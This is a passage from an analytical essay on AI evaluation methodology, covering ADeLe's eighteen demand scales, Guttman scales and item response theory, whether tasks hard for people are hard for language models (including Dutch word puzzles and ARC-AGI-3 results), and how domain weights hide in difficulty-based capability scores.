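Researchers also disagree about how many dimensions there are. In factor analyses of language models' benchmark scores, Burnell and colleagues found three factors, which they interpreted as reasoning, comprehension and language modelling, while Ilić and colleagues found a single general factor. The two studies were only a few months apart, and *General Scales* suggests that their results differed because they sampled different models. A sample that runs from tiny models to very large ones will tend to produce one factor, since the large ones do better at almost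 everything. The results also depend on the tests. If every model passes a test, or every model fails it, the scores don't vary and so can't correlate with anything, and the analysis can miss an ability that the test measures.

### Eighteen scales fixed in advance

In *General Scales* (*Nature*, 2026), Lexin Zhou and colleagues avoid this problem by defining the dimensions before looking at any results. Their method is called ADeLe, for "annotated demand levels". Psychologists had already tried rating items by their demands. In the linear logistic test model, an item's difficulty is a weighted sum of its rated demands, so an evaluator can predict the difficulty of a new item. But that model gives each agent only one ability, and its weights come from the results of the group tested. ADeLe gives each agent a separate ability on every scale and estimates each one from that agent's results alone.

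Eleven of the 18 scales cover cognitive abilities, such as comprehension, logical reasoning and understanding other minds. Five cover knowledge of natural science, social science and humanities, applied science, formal science, and everyday life. The other two are atypicality, which is high for unusual items that a model is unlikely to have memorized, and volume, which is high for items that involve a lot of work. An item with ten simple additions, marked correct only if all ten are right, has a higher volume than an item with one addition but the same demand for quantitative reasoning. A nineteenth rating, unguessability, runs from 0 to 100 and is low for multiple-choice questions with few options.

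Each of the 18 scales has a rubric that describes levels 0 to 5+ and gives three examples of each. OpenAI's GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 items from 63 tasks in 20 published benchmarks, producing 289,944 ratings.

Zhou and colleagues checked the ratings against the consensus of a group of people on 900 cases. They used an agreement index that is 1 when raters agree exactly and about 0 when their ratings vary as much as random ones. GPT-4o averaged 0.86, DeepSeek-V3 0.83, and the much smaller LLaMA-3.1-8B 0.74. When GPT-4o rated 200 multiple-choice questions again with the options in a different order, its agreement with its earlier ratings was 0.92.

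These are good results, although some of the agreement is easy to reach. For example, many items require no understanding of other minds, and raters can hardly disagree about those. Some ratings also differed widely. For a question about the results of fertilization, people rated the demand for applied science at 0 and GPT-4o rated it at 4.

GPT-4o was also one of the 15 models tested, so the same weaknesses could have affected both its ratings and its answers. Zhou and colleagues found almost no correlation, −0.06 on average, between its disagreements with people and its failures on the items. The correlations for individual scales ranged from −0.35 to 0.38, but each is based on only about 50 items.

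### From ratings to an ability

With six levels on each of 19 dimensions, there are about 600 trillion possible combinations, so no test could cover the whole surface. ADeLe draws a separate curve for each scale instead:

1. For each level of the chosen scale, keep only the items rated at that level on which no other demand is higher.
2. Calculate the model's success rate on those items, from level 1 to level 5.
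3. Fit a logistic curve to the success rates. All levels count equally, except that a level with fewer than 100 items counts for proportionally less.
4. Take the area under the curve, starting from zero, as the model's ability.

An item rated 4 for logic and 3 for formal science counts toward the logic curve only. An item rated 4 for both counts toward both curves, and a failure lowers both estimates even if only one weakness caused it.

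Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the research for a general audience, describes ability as the difficulty at which a model succeeds half the time. The area under the curve and the 50% point are nearly equal only if the curve starts close to 100%. For example, a logistic curve that starts at 77% and crosses 50% at level 4 has an area of 4.9. The difference matters most for models that fail many easy items, such as the older ones in the study.

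Because levels count equally, adding hard items to the test needn't change a model's ability, just as doubling the easy questions left the capabilities of agents C and D unchanged. An average score, by contrast, depends on the benchmark as well as the system, as the 2025 preprint of the paper points out. But extra items add weight to a level that has fewer than 100, and they change the success rate at their level if the model succeeds on them more or less often than on the existing ones.

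### The artificial anchor

The strongest models still solve many of the hardest items, so their results alone may not show where the curve reaches 50%. Zhou and colleagues add an artificial point at level 20, where they assume every model fails, and give it as much weight as all the real levels combined.

Suppose a model solves 90% of the items at every level from 1 to 5. Its results form a flat line that never reaches 50%. If we fit a logistic regression with an anchor that has the same weight as the five levels, the model's ability depends on where we put the anchor:

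| Level of the anchor | Estimated ability |
|---|---|
| 10 | 5.8 |
| 20 | 8.1 |
| 40 | about 12 |

The anchor has little effect on a model whose success rate falls well below 50% by level 5. But the published ability charts run up to 8, and no rubric distinguishes levels above 5. An ability above 5 is therefore an extrapolation, and its value depends partly on the anchor.

### Scales with few items

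Some curves are less certain because they use far fewer items than others. The curve for applied science knowledge uses 7,023 items, compared with 343 for understanding other minds and 290 for expression, which has only one item at level 5. The start of every curve is also uncertain, because no scale has more than 85 items at level 1 and the test has no items rated 0 on every scale.

This is partly because the items come from existing benchmarks, which mostly test knowledge and reasoning. The selection rule then removes more items. For example, a question that requires a careful explanation doesn't count toward the expression curve if it requires even more knowledge of chemistry.

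On 14 of the 18 scales, success fell as the demand rose, with rank correlations below −0.25. The correlations were weak on the other four, which cover spatial reasoning, understanding other minds, everyday knowledge, and social science and humanities. The one for spatial reasoning wasn't even negative. Zhou and colleagues attribute the weak correlations to the choice of benchmarks and keep the four scales. They may be right, but if success hardly depends on the demand level, an ability score read from the curve means little. METR excludes some benchmarks from its time horizon estimates for the same reason.

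### What the profiles add

Six of the 15 models came from OpenAI, five were from Meta's LLaMA family, and four were small models that DeepSeek trained on the outputs of its reasoning model R1. All date from early 2025 or before. On the knowledge scales, ability depended mostly on model size. Reasoning models did better than ordinary ones on logic, quantitative reasoning, abstraction and understanding other minds. In both the LLaMA and DeepSeek families, the largest model did only slightly better than the second-largest on nearly every scale.

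The demand ratings can also explain why benchmarks that supposedly measure the same ability give conflicting results. A DeepSeek model with 14 billion parameters scores close to 100% on GSM8K, a set of primary-school mathematics problems. On OlymMATH, a set of olympiad problems, it scores 61.8% on the easy half and 13.3% on the hard half. People could cite the GSM8K score as evidence that the model can reason, or the score on the hard olympiad problems as evidence that it can't. In Zhou and colleagues' ratings, GSM8K is near the bottom of the reasoning scales, the easy olympiad problems are mostly around level 3, and the hard ones are mostly at level 4, close to the limit of the model's ability.

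The ratings suggest that some tests of reasoning mostly measure something other than reasoning. GPQA's questions have the highest ratings on the knowledge scales, while their reasoning demands centre on level 3. The Diamond subset is harder than the full set, yet its reasoning demands are slightly lower.

Zhou and colleagues' verdict on *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee et al., 2025) is easier to dispute. That paper found that reasoning models collapse on puzzles such as the Towers of Hanoi as the number of pieces grows, and presented this as evidence against their ability to reason. Zhou and colleagues reply that adding pieces mainly raises volume, while the reasoning demands stay at roughly levels 2 to 4. But this conclusion follows partly from their decision to put volume on a separate scale. Someone who considers keeping a long plan free of errors part of reasoning would count the same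 failures as reasoning failures.

### Predicting success on new items

If the scales capture what makes an item hard, they should predict which items a model will solve. For each model, Zhou and colleagues trained a random forest, a program that combines many decision trees, to predict success from an item's 18 demand levels and its unguessability. They tested it on new items from tasks in the training data, on tasks excluded from training, and on whole benchmarks excluded from training.

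They measured the program's accuracy with AUROC, the chance that the program gives a higher probability of success to a randomly chosen item the model solved than to a randomly chosen item it failed. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ordering scores 1. The table averages these scores over the 15 models, with more weight on the more accurate models.

| Information about each item | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
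|---|---|---|---|
| All 18 demands and unguessability | 0.838 | 0.811 | 0.747 |
| The six most useful ratings | 0.811 | 0.784 | 0.742 |
| Only atypicality, volume and unguessability | 0.742 | 0.701 | 0.644 |
| One overall difficulty rating | 0.729 | 0.704 | 0.699 |

With all the ratings, the predicted probabilities were off by an average of 2.4 percentage points on new tasks and 3.8 on new benchmarks. Two captions in the paper's supplement swap the results for new tasks and new benchmarks, but its other tables show the correct labels.

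For the last row of the table, GPT-4o rated how difficult each item seemed on a scale from 1 to 5. Several scales predict success better than that single rating, but their advantage shrinks from 0.109 on familiar tasks to 0.048 on new benchmarks. Six ratings predict success on new benchmarks almost as well as all 19, although Zhou and colleagues chose the six partly for how well they predicted these same models' results.

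The advantage of several scales on new benchmarks also varies between models. For GPT-4o, the single rating scored 0.73 and the full set, with DeepSeek-V3 as the rater, scored 0.80. For o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, both scored 0.67. The case for several scales is weaker for o1, which is closer to today's models than GPT-4o is.

Microsoft reports that the method predicts performance on new tasks with about 88% accuracy for models like GPT-4o. The figure probably comes from GPT-4o's AUROC of 0.881, which was measured on familiar tasks and isn't a percentage of correct predictions. GPT-4o solved 71% of the items, so always predicting success would be right 71% of the time.

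These predictions are stronger evidence for the demand ratings than for the ability scores, because the random forest never uses the abilities. Zhou and colleagues also tried a formula that does. For each of the 18 scales, it turns the gap between ability and demand into a probability with the Rasch formula. It then adds a nineteenth value for guessability and takes an average of all 19:

prediction = (average of each valueʳ)^(1/r)

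The choice of r determines how far a strength can make up for a weakness. With r = 1 the formula gives an ordinary average, and as r approaches zero it becomes the geometric mean. With only the two demands in the French problem, the ordinary average would give agent Q a 50% chance and the geometric mean would give it 21%. With a large negative r, the weakest ability alone would decide the result.

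The AUROC was 0.741 for the ordinary average, 0.738 for the geometric mean and 0.757 for r = 0.25. These values are too close to show whether abilities compensate for one another. All three are well below the random forest's 0.838 on familiar tasks, so the ability profile loses some of the predictive information in the ratings.

### How independent are the scales?

The preprint describes a model's ability profile as completely independent of other models, which is true of the calculation once the items have been rated. The profile still depends on the people who wrote the rubrics, the human population the levels are based on, and the mix of items.

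The researchers wrote the rubrics themselves, adapting the cognitive scales from earlier lists based on human psychology, animal research and AI research. One source was Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which Hendrycks and colleagues also used to choose their ten domains. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that every such list reflects a culture, partly because people have to be able to understand it. A different team might have merged the three scales for metacognition (thinking about one's own thinking) or split comprehension into several parts.

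The levels are supposed to be comparable across scales because they are all defined by how many people can solve an item. An item is at level n if a sample of 10^n people has a 95% chance of including somebody who answers it correctly. This means that about 26% of people could solve an item at level 1, about 3% at level 2, and about 3 in 10,000 at level 4. The ability to solve level 4 items should therefore be equally rare in logic and in social understanding.

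However, GPT-4o assigns the levels by reading descriptions and examples, not by testing people, and the results don't always fit the definition. In the Sally-Anne test, Sally puts a marble in a basket, Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away, and the test-taker has to say where Sally will look for it. The preprint says this may be level 4 for understanding other minds, yet most children can pass it by about age five. If level 4 is much easier on that scale than on the logic scale, a model with an ability of 4 on both isn't equally good at both.

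The definition also makes ratios between abilities hard to interpret, although Zhou and colleagues call the scales ratio scales. Each level up corresponds to a sample ten times as large, so an ability of 4 is twice an ability of 2 but corresponds to a sample 100 times as large.

The mix of items matters because most items make several demands at once. A model may solve most level 4 logic problems that need little mathematics, but few that also need level 4 knowledge of formal science. Both kinds count toward its logic curve, so its estimated logic ability depends on the share of each in the test. The mix of mazes and card games affected the success rate at a single difficulty in the same way. Zhou and colleagues accept that, under their selection rule, the curves depend on how the demands are correlated in the test. Items that make only one demand would solve the problem, but they are hard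 to find.

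## Are the tasks that people find hard also hard for machines?

With one difficulty scale or eighteen, an ability score is useful only if an agent that solves a task usually solves easier ones too. Otherwise, we can infer little about its performance on other tasks from the hardest ones it reliably solves. In *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, Burden (2024) imagines that Deep Blue could beat a world champion but lose to an amateur, and asks whether such a system is good at chess. A single chess rating couldn't describe it, because a rating implies that the player will usually beat weaker opponents.

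### The Guttman scale

The strictest form of this assumption is the Guttman scale, which the sociologist Louis Guttman developed for questionnaires in the 1940s. On a perfect Guttman scale, an agent that solves an item also solves every easier one, so its total score is enough to identify which items it solved. Five items allow 32 patterns of success and failure, but only six fit the scale: no items solved, the easiest one, the easiest two, and so on up to all five. Agent E, which solved the three easiest of five Rasch items, fits the scale. Agent F solved the three hardest, so predicting its results from its total of 3 would be wrong on four of the five items.

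On a perfect scale, the tasks must also have the same order of difficulty for every agent, so for any two agents, one must solve everything that the other solves. If a calculator can multiply numbers that a child can't, and the child can understand a story that the calculator can't, no order of the tasks fits both.

Real results are never this tidy, so Guttman accepted a scale if the total scores reproduced about 90% of the individual results. That is a weak requirement when the items are easy. If agents solve each item 90% of the time, always predicting success will be correct 90% of the time, even without knowing which items are harder.

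Under item response theory, an agent can fail an easier item and solve a harder one, but this is less likely the further apart the two items are in difficulty. In the Rasch model, an agent that solves exactly one of two items solves the harder one 27% of the time if they are one unit apart, and 5% of the time if they are three units apart. An agent can therefore fail an easy task occasionally without contradicting the scale, but frequent failures on very easy tasks are evidence against it. Person-fit statistics can detect this pattern.

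An agent's results can depart from the human order of difficulty in two ways. They may fluctuate, so that the agent fails an easy task on one attempt and solves it on the next. Or the agent may have a stable order of difficulty of its own and fail the same easy tasks every time. Repeating the tasks helps to distinguish the two.

### Differential item functioning

Differential item functioning, in which an item is harder for one group than for another of equal ability, can't be read from success rates alone. Suppose that 80 of 100 people solve an item, but only 50 of 100 models do:

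| Score on the other items | People | People who solve the item | Models | Models that solve the item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20 | 8 (40%) | 80 | 32 (40%) |
| High | 80 | 72 (90%) | 20 | 18 (90%) |

People and models with similar scores do equally well on this item, so it shows no differential functioning. The models just have lower scores. If only 60% of the high-scoring models solved it, the item would be harder for them than we would expect from their other results. In the Rasch model, such an item has two difficulties. If these are 0 for people and 2 for models, a person with an ability of 1 solves it 73% of the time and a model with the same ability 27%.

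This check uses the other items to establish that two agents are equally able. It works well if only a few items favour one group. But if half the items favour people and the other half favour models, each group looks more able on the half that favours it. The results can't show which half is biased, so somebody has to decide which items count as fair.

### Failures on easy items

The best-known evidence that the order of task difficulty differs between language models and people comes from a *Nature* paper, *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024). It has the same first author as *General Scales*. Zhou and colleagues tested 32 models released between 2020 and 2023, from OpenAI's GPT family, Meta's LLaMA family and the open BLOOM project.

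The tasks came from five domains. In four of them, Zhou and colleagues surveyed people to find which measurable feature of a task best matched how hard people thought it was. In the fifth, science questions, they used people's difficulty ratings directly. They then converted every value into the percentage of people expected to fail the task.

| Domain | Items | Measure of difficulty | Easiest published example | Expected to fail |
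|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 3,142 | Number of carries | 24427 plus 7120 | 35% |
| Anagrams | 1,570 | Number of letters | Unscramble "efe" | 18% |
| Geography | 2,341 | Obscurity of the city named | Largest city within 27 km of Toronto | 92% |
| Science | 1,544 | Human ratings | What light does when it shines through a diamond | 37% |
| Transforming text | 730 | Length and amount of editing | Extract the domain from an email address | 39% |

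Each model received every item in 15 wordings. Success fell as the expected difficulty rose, and the correlations were high in every case except BLOOM on addition. Human difficulty was therefore a good predictor of the models' success.

But the models also failed on the easiest items. No LLaMA model got 60% right at the lowest difficulty level in any domain. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5-turbo mainly on items of medium and high difficulty. It showed no clear improvement on easy items except in science, where it was almost perfect up to medium difficulty. Zhou and colleagues suggest that developers may have pursued higher benchmark scores by training on more difficult examples, since a model can score higher without getting all the easy ones right.

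Even geography questions near the bottom of the difficulty range are hard for most people, so failing the easiest ones is less surprising than failing to add two small numbers. The difficulty measures may also miss what makes a task hard for a machine. People see an anagram as separate letters, but a language model reads text in chunks that often contain several letters, so even a short anagram can be hard for it.

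Fluctuation probably explains some of the other failures. Zhou and colleagues describe models that can add 50-digit numbers but fail at "Add 3913 and 92", and then succeed when the user types "3913 + 92 =". Their success depends on the wording, so the failure doesn't show that small sums are harder for these models than large ones.

They also report that models trained to follow instructions or human feedback matched human difficulty less closely than the raw models. This comparison is weaker because it relies on generality, which is one divided by an agent's spread. An agent that succeeds half the time on the easiest tenth of the scale, and never beyond it, has ten times the generality of one that succeeds half the time across the whole scale. Weak models can therefore appear to match human difficulty better just because their successes cover a shorter range.

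### Newer models

The 2024 study left out models that reason at length before answering. In a follow-up document, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues collected dozens of similar failures by newer models, including o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They call these examples anecdotal, and a collection of failures can't show how often these models fail.

van Noord and Voors (2026), in *The Shared Word*, provide more systematic evidence from Dutch word puzzles. Each puzzle has three clues to different meanings of one word. For example, *advocaat* is a football coach's surname, an alcoholic drink and a lawyer. Three people attempted each of the 200 puzzles, and the table groups the puzzles by how many of them succeeded.

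| People who solved the puzzle | Puzzles | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol, no reasoning | GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43 | 31.8% | 31.4% | 46.5% | 72.5% |
| One | 47 | 45.4% | 50.0% | 63.5% | 90.4% |
| Two | 53 | 62.6% | 68.6% | 75.8% | 93.4% |
| All three | 57 | 78.1% | 78.9% | 87.4% | 95.3% |

All four columns rise from top to bottom. The other models that van Noord and Voors tested show the same pattern, except that some small models with very low scores did no better on puzzles that two people solved than on puzzles that only one solved. The difficulty for people and models matches partly because puzzles with common words as answers were easier for both.

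Newer results show progress on easy items too, which revises the claim that progress comes only on hard ones. Between GPT-4o and GPT-5.6 Sol with maximum reasoning, the failure rate on the easiest puzzles, which all three people solved, fell from 21.9% to 4.7%. This was a larger proportional drop than on the hardest puzzles, where the rate fell from 68.2% to 27.5%. Sol attempted each puzzle with the clues in six different orders, and it still failed 16 of its 342 attempts at the easiest ones.

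Three people are too few to measure a puzzle's difficulty well. If half of all Dutch speakers can solve a puzzle, there is a one-in-eight chance that all three people will fail it, and the same chance that all three will solve it. The true relationship between human and machine difficulty may therefore be stronger than the table suggests. This evidence also comes from only one kind of puzzle. C-test ONE gives a similar result, but a language model set its difficulties.

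Models are much worse at judging what people find hard. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025), GPT-5's estimates of difficulty had a rank correlation of only 0.34 with actual difficulty for students, compared with 0.44 for the older GPT-4.1. The models agreed more with one another than with the student results, and they tended to rate items as too easy. *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (2026) found the same tendency in GPT-5.4 on questions from a large reading and writing test. So an evaluator can't get a human difficulty scale just by asking a model how hard each item is. GPT-4o's ratings in *General Scales* agreed closely with human ratings, but it was following detailed rubrics about what an item demands, not predicting how many students would fail it.

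"Difficulty" can also mean how hard an answer is to mark. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026) reports that human difficulty doesn't explain difficulty for language models, but this result concerns the marking of short answers. The answers that human markers disagreed on were not reliably the ones that models marked badly. Disagreement between markers often comes from a vague marking scheme, so this finding is weak evidence about whether models solve the problems that people solve.

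### ARC-AGI-3

The clearest recent example of tasks that are much harder for machines than for people is ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions. Players have to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, people can solve all of the games. The organisation's paper on the benchmark, revised in April 2026, reports that the best frontier model scored 0.50% at the March release.

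| Model | Test set-up | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Best frontier model, March 2026 | Official | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | Official | 7.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Standard | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

These figures are not the share of games solved, because the score also takes into account how many actions the agent used.

The order of task difficulty was very different for GPT-5.6 Sol than for people. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) credits the model with proving the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing open problem in mathematics, yet it did badly on games that members of the public can solve.

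Part of the reason was the test set-up. The Decoder reported that the official set-up discarded the model's reasoning after every action. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and used summaries of older material, the score roughly tripled. In one game, no frontier model on the leaderboard had solved any level beyond the first, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six in OpenAI's set-up. Burden gives the example of a dog that scores zero on a written intelligence test because it can't read. The model's score was low partly for a similar reason, because the test's format interfered with the ability it was supposed to measure.

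ARC Prize now reports results from two set-ups. In the Standard set-up, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. Astra's Standard score rose from 17.5% at low reasoning effort to 62.7% at the maximum, but with the Provider Adapter it scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every effort setting. Much of the remaining difficulty therefore seems to have been keeping track of earlier reasoning. People remember what they were thinking a move ago, so the Provider Adapter is arguably the fairer comparison with them, although the Standard set-up is better for comparing different companies' models on equal terms.

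With the Provider Adapter, Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected machines to need many more actions than people even after they learned to solve the games. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the players who completed it, so it leaves out anyone who got stuck.

The claim that people can solve every task also describes a group, not a typical person. For the previous version, ARC-AGI-2, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that between two and ten people attempted each task and at least two solved it. A task that eight out of ten people failed could therefore count as solvable by people. Group and individual results also differed widely on the Dutch puzzles. The two people who attempted all 200 scored 49.5% and 61%, but 78.5% of the puzzles were solved by at least one of the three people.

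ARC Prize also looks for tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI. A large gap between people and AI on such a benchmark shows that their orders of difficulty differ somewhere, but not how much they differ over tasks in general. For the same reason, Astra's results don't show that the orders now agree. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize doesn't claim that they represent the open-endedness of the real world.

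### Changing the scale or keeping it

If the order of task difficulty differs between machines and people, evaluators can use a scale fitted to machines. They can estimate difficulties from the results of many models, as in item response theory, or calculate them with a reference model, as in C-test ONE. Such a scale should predict the results of similar models better than human difficulty does.

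A drawback of a machine scale is that "easy" no longer means easy for people. If nearly every model fails a puzzle that most people solve, the scale rates it as hard, and the next model that fails it looks normal. A machine scale can also go out of date quickly. In March 2026, the ARC-AGI-3 games would have been near the top of any scale fitted to the leading models, but six months later Astra could solve nearly all of them. A machine scale based on test results also depends on which models took the test.

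The other option is to keep the human scale and treat irregular success as a finding about the agent. METR's use of human working time fits this approach. The approach suits people who decide which tasks to give a model, because they go by how hard a task looks to them. They also can't rely on catching the errors afterwards. When Zhou and colleagues asked people to check the models' answers, they missed few wrong answers on easy additions and on a wider range of anagrams, but the other domains had no range of difficulty where this was true.

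If difficulty is measured by how people perform, some agents have no meaningful single level of ability, so evaluators should report success on easy tasks alongside the 50% point. Human results also can't rank the difficulty of tasks that everyone failed, even if a machine can solve many of them. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the puzzles that all three people failed. Some irregularity in an agent's results reflects a difference from people rather than a defect, just as a calculator isn't defective because it can do long division but can't read.

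The human scale is still the better choice for a claim about the hardest tasks a system reliably solves, because the people who rely on that claim will judge difficulty by human standards. Rating several demands separately can make some of the irregularities predictable. *General Scales* describes a system with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 facing an item with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The system exceeds three of the demands, but we should expect it to fail because its second ability is too low. This works only if the ratings include whatever makes the item hard for the machine. For example, no rating of a puzzle game's demands would have revealed that the test set-up was discarding the player's reasoning after every move.

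## Does difficulty weighting remove arbitrary domain weights?

Even if everybody agreed on how hard each task was, an evaluator would still have to decide how many tasks to take from each domain. In a domain sum, that decision can reverse a ranking, as splitting verbal reasoning in two did for agents A and B. Measuring by difficulty avoids the problem for an agent that is equally good at everything. For other agents, the result still depends on domain weights, but they are harder to see.

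### When the mix of domains makes no difference

Repeating the items at one difficulty doesn't change an agent characteristic curve, which is why doubling the easy questions left the capabilities of agents C and D unchanged. The curve stays the same only if the evaluator repeats all the items at that level or adds new ones typical of it. If an agent solves 12 of the 20 items at a level, adding 20 copies of one item it fails would lower its success rate from 60% to 30%.

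The mix of domains also makes no difference if the agent is equally good in every domain at each difficulty. Let ψ(h) be its success rate at difficulty h in every domain, and let w_d(h) be the share of items at that difficulty that come from domain d. The shares add up to 1, so the overall success rate is:

Σ w_d(h) × ψ(h) = ψ(h) × Σ w_d(h) = ψ(h)

The shares can even change from one difficulty to the next without changing the curve, the capability, the 50% point or the spread.

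A domain sum has a similar property, since an agent that scores 60% in every domain averages 60% under any weights. But equal ability rarely produces equal scores, because tests in different domains are rarely equally hard. Suppose an agent solves every item up to difficulty 5 and none above it, in both mathematics and coding. The mathematics test has one item at each difficulty from 1 to 5, and the coding test has one at each difficulty from 4 to 8. The agent scores 100% in mathematics and 40% in coding. It averages 70% with equal weights and 85% if mathematics counts three times as much as coding, but its ability on the difficulty scale is 5 in both domains. Measuring by difficulty therefore removes the part of the weighting problem that comes from some domains having easier tests than others.

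### When an agent is better in one domain

Suppose agent T solves every task up to difficulty 8 in domain X, but only up to difficulty 2 in domain Y. Between those two difficulties, its success rate equals the share of tasks that come from X. If that share is the same at every difficulty, the results are:

| Share of X | Share of Y | Success rate between 2 and 8 | Capability | 50% point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
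| 3/4 | 1/4 | 75% | 6.5 | 8 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 50% | 5 | undefined (any point from 2 to 8) |
| 1/4 | 3/4 | 25% | 3.5 | 2 |

T's capability is 8 times the share of X plus 2 times the share of Y. If the domain shares are the same at every difficulty, a similar formula holds for curves of any shape, because the area under a weighted average of curves is the weighted average of their areas. Capability is therefore a domain sum that uses the agent's ability in each domain instead of its score. If X and Y each have half the tasks, T's capability is 5. If Y is then split into two domains and each of the three domains gets a third of the tasks, T's capability falls to 4.

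When agents have sharp limits like T's, a domain with more than half the tasks determines the 50% point by itself. If only a quarter of the tasks come from X, T could improve from 8 to 20 in X without changing its 50% point. At higher required success rates, a smaller domain can limit an agent's score. T has an 80% point of 8 only if more than 80% of the tasks come from X, and at a required success rate of 99%, any domain with more than 1% of the tasks can set the limit.

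If the mix of domains changes with difficulty, it can completely hide the gap between them. Suppose a test includes both domains up to difficulty 2, only X between 2 and 5, and only Y above 5. T solves everything up to 5 and nothing harder. Its capability and 50% point are both 5 and its spread is zero, so its curve is identical to that of an agent that reaches exactly 5 in both domains. If the test instead has only Y between 2 and 5 and only X above 5, T's capability is still 5 but its spread is 4.2, and it appears to fail medium tasks while solving hard ones. To tell these cases apart, the evaluator has to plot a separate curve for each domain, which again requires a list of domains.

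### The common scale as a hidden weight

The example assumes that a task of difficulty 5 is equally hard in X and Y. The rule that equates the two difficulties also acts as a weight. Suppose another evaluator doubles the difficulty rating of every Y task, leaves the X ratings alone, and again takes half the tasks at each difficulty from each domain. Agent U reaches 4 in X and 5 in Y on the original scale.

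| Scale for Y | T in X and Y | T's capability | U in X and Y | U's capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8 and 2 | 5 | 4 and 5 | 4.5 |
| Doubled | 8 and 4 | 6 | 4 and 10 | 7 |

Doubling Y's scale affects the ranking the same way as doubling Y's weight. Here, stretching the scale by more than a third puts U ahead.

Rescaling one domain can also reverse the order of two agents' 50% points. A rescaling that keeps all the tasks in the same order can't do this on falling curves, but stretching one domain's scale moves its tasks past those of other domains. Suppose the test also has a domain Z, in which T reaches 6 and U reaches 7, and each domain supplies a third of the tasks. On the original scale, T's 50% point is 6 and U's is 5. After Y's difficulties double, T's is still 6 but U's is 7.

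The standard for success can have a similar effect. In his 2015 paper on universal psychometrics tasks, Hernández-Orallo considers combining the dolphin's dot-counting task with Raven's matrices, the pattern puzzles used in IQ tests. He says adding the two results makes no sense if, for example, scores run from 0 to 0.1 on one task and from 0.5 to 1 on the other. Instead, he applies a tolerance to each task, as in his definition of difficulty.

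The tolerances then determine how much each task matters. He notes that if they make one task much easier than the other, the easy task will dominate the combination. For example, an agent that scores 0.8 on an easy task and 0.4 on a hard one averages 0.6. If the evaluator accepts 0.6 for the pair, the agent can pass without improving on the hard task.

Every method in the table needs a rule for matching difficulties across domains:

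| Method | Tasks from two domains are equally hard if | Who or what sets the rule | What would make one domain's tasks count as harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item response theory | agents of the same estimated ability solve them equally often | The agents and items in the fit | Testing more agents that are weak in that domain |
| Solution complexity | their simplest acceptable solutions have the same length or Kt | Whoever chooses the reference machine and the tolerance | Choosing a machine that knows less about the domain |
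| Human time | skilled people take equally long over them | Whoever chooses the people to time | Timing newcomers instead of experts |
| Rubrics | raters give them the same level | Whoever writes the levels and examples | Illustrating the high levels with easier examples |

These rules can rank the same tasks differently. A thousand-piece jigsaw is harder than a good riddle on a scale of human time, because the jigsaw takes hours and the riddle takes a minute. However, most people can finish the jigsaw but most can't solve the riddle, so the riddle is harder on a scale like ADeLe's, which defines its levels by how many people can solve an item. Switching from one scale to the other changes how much riddles count relative to jigsaws, even if the number of each stays the same.

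### Extra items on a fitted scale

In item response theory, the number of items from each domain also affects what the scale measures. Suppose four agents take a test with ten X items and ten Y items. One agent solves everything, one solves only the X items, one solves only the Y items, and one solves nothing. The evaluator then adds ten more Y items, with these results:

| Test | X specialist's total | Y specialist's total | Correlation of an X item with the total | Correlation of a Y item with the total |
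|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 X items and 10 Y items | 10 | 10 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 10 X items and 20 Y items | 10 | 20 | 0.45 | 0.89 |

When agents take the same test, the Rasch model ranks them by total score, so the specialists tie on the shorter test and the Y specialist leads on the longer one.

The two-parameter model can make the effect stronger because it weights items by their discrimination, which is roughly indicated by how well each item correlates with the total score. On the longer test, the total mostly measures Y, so Y items gain weight and X items lose it, just as similar benchmarks can pull Epoch's index towards the skill they share. If the evaluator used the correlations in the table as weights, the Y specialist would lead by four to one instead of two to one. This can happen just because Y items are easier to collect, even if nobody prefers Y.

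Chess ratings have the same weakness. The Elo system uses the same S-shaped curve as the Rasch model, with an opponent's rating in place of an item's difficulty. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) proves that the ratings stop changing when each player's predicted wins add up to its actual wins, regardless of which opponents it beat. The mix of opponents therefore matters as much as the mix of items.

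*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with three players. The top player beats the middle one in 55% of games and the bottom one in 90%, and the middle player beats the bottom one in 52%. If the pool contains ten copies of the middle player, Elo predicts that the top player will beat the bottom one in only about 63% of games.

### Alternatives to a weighted total

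An evaluator could report only an agent's ability in its weakest domain, which is 2 for T and 4 for U. This needs no weights, and splitting a domain into two equal halves doesn't change the result. It would suit anyone who shares Reynolds's doubts about giving a system credit for speed when it can't store memories.

But the lowest ability depends heavily on the list of domains, because adding a single domain can reduce it to zero. *A Definition of AGI* gives GPT-5 a zero for storing long-term memories, so GPT-5's overall result would be zero by this measure. The lowest ability also depends on the common scale. If the evaluator stretches Y's scale by more than a factor of two, T's lowest ability rises above U's.

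Measurement error creates another problem. Suppose an agent's true ability is 5 in every domain, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The lowest of ten estimates will be about 3.5 on average, and the lowest of twenty will be about 3.1. An agent can therefore look weaker just because the evaluator tested it in more domains.

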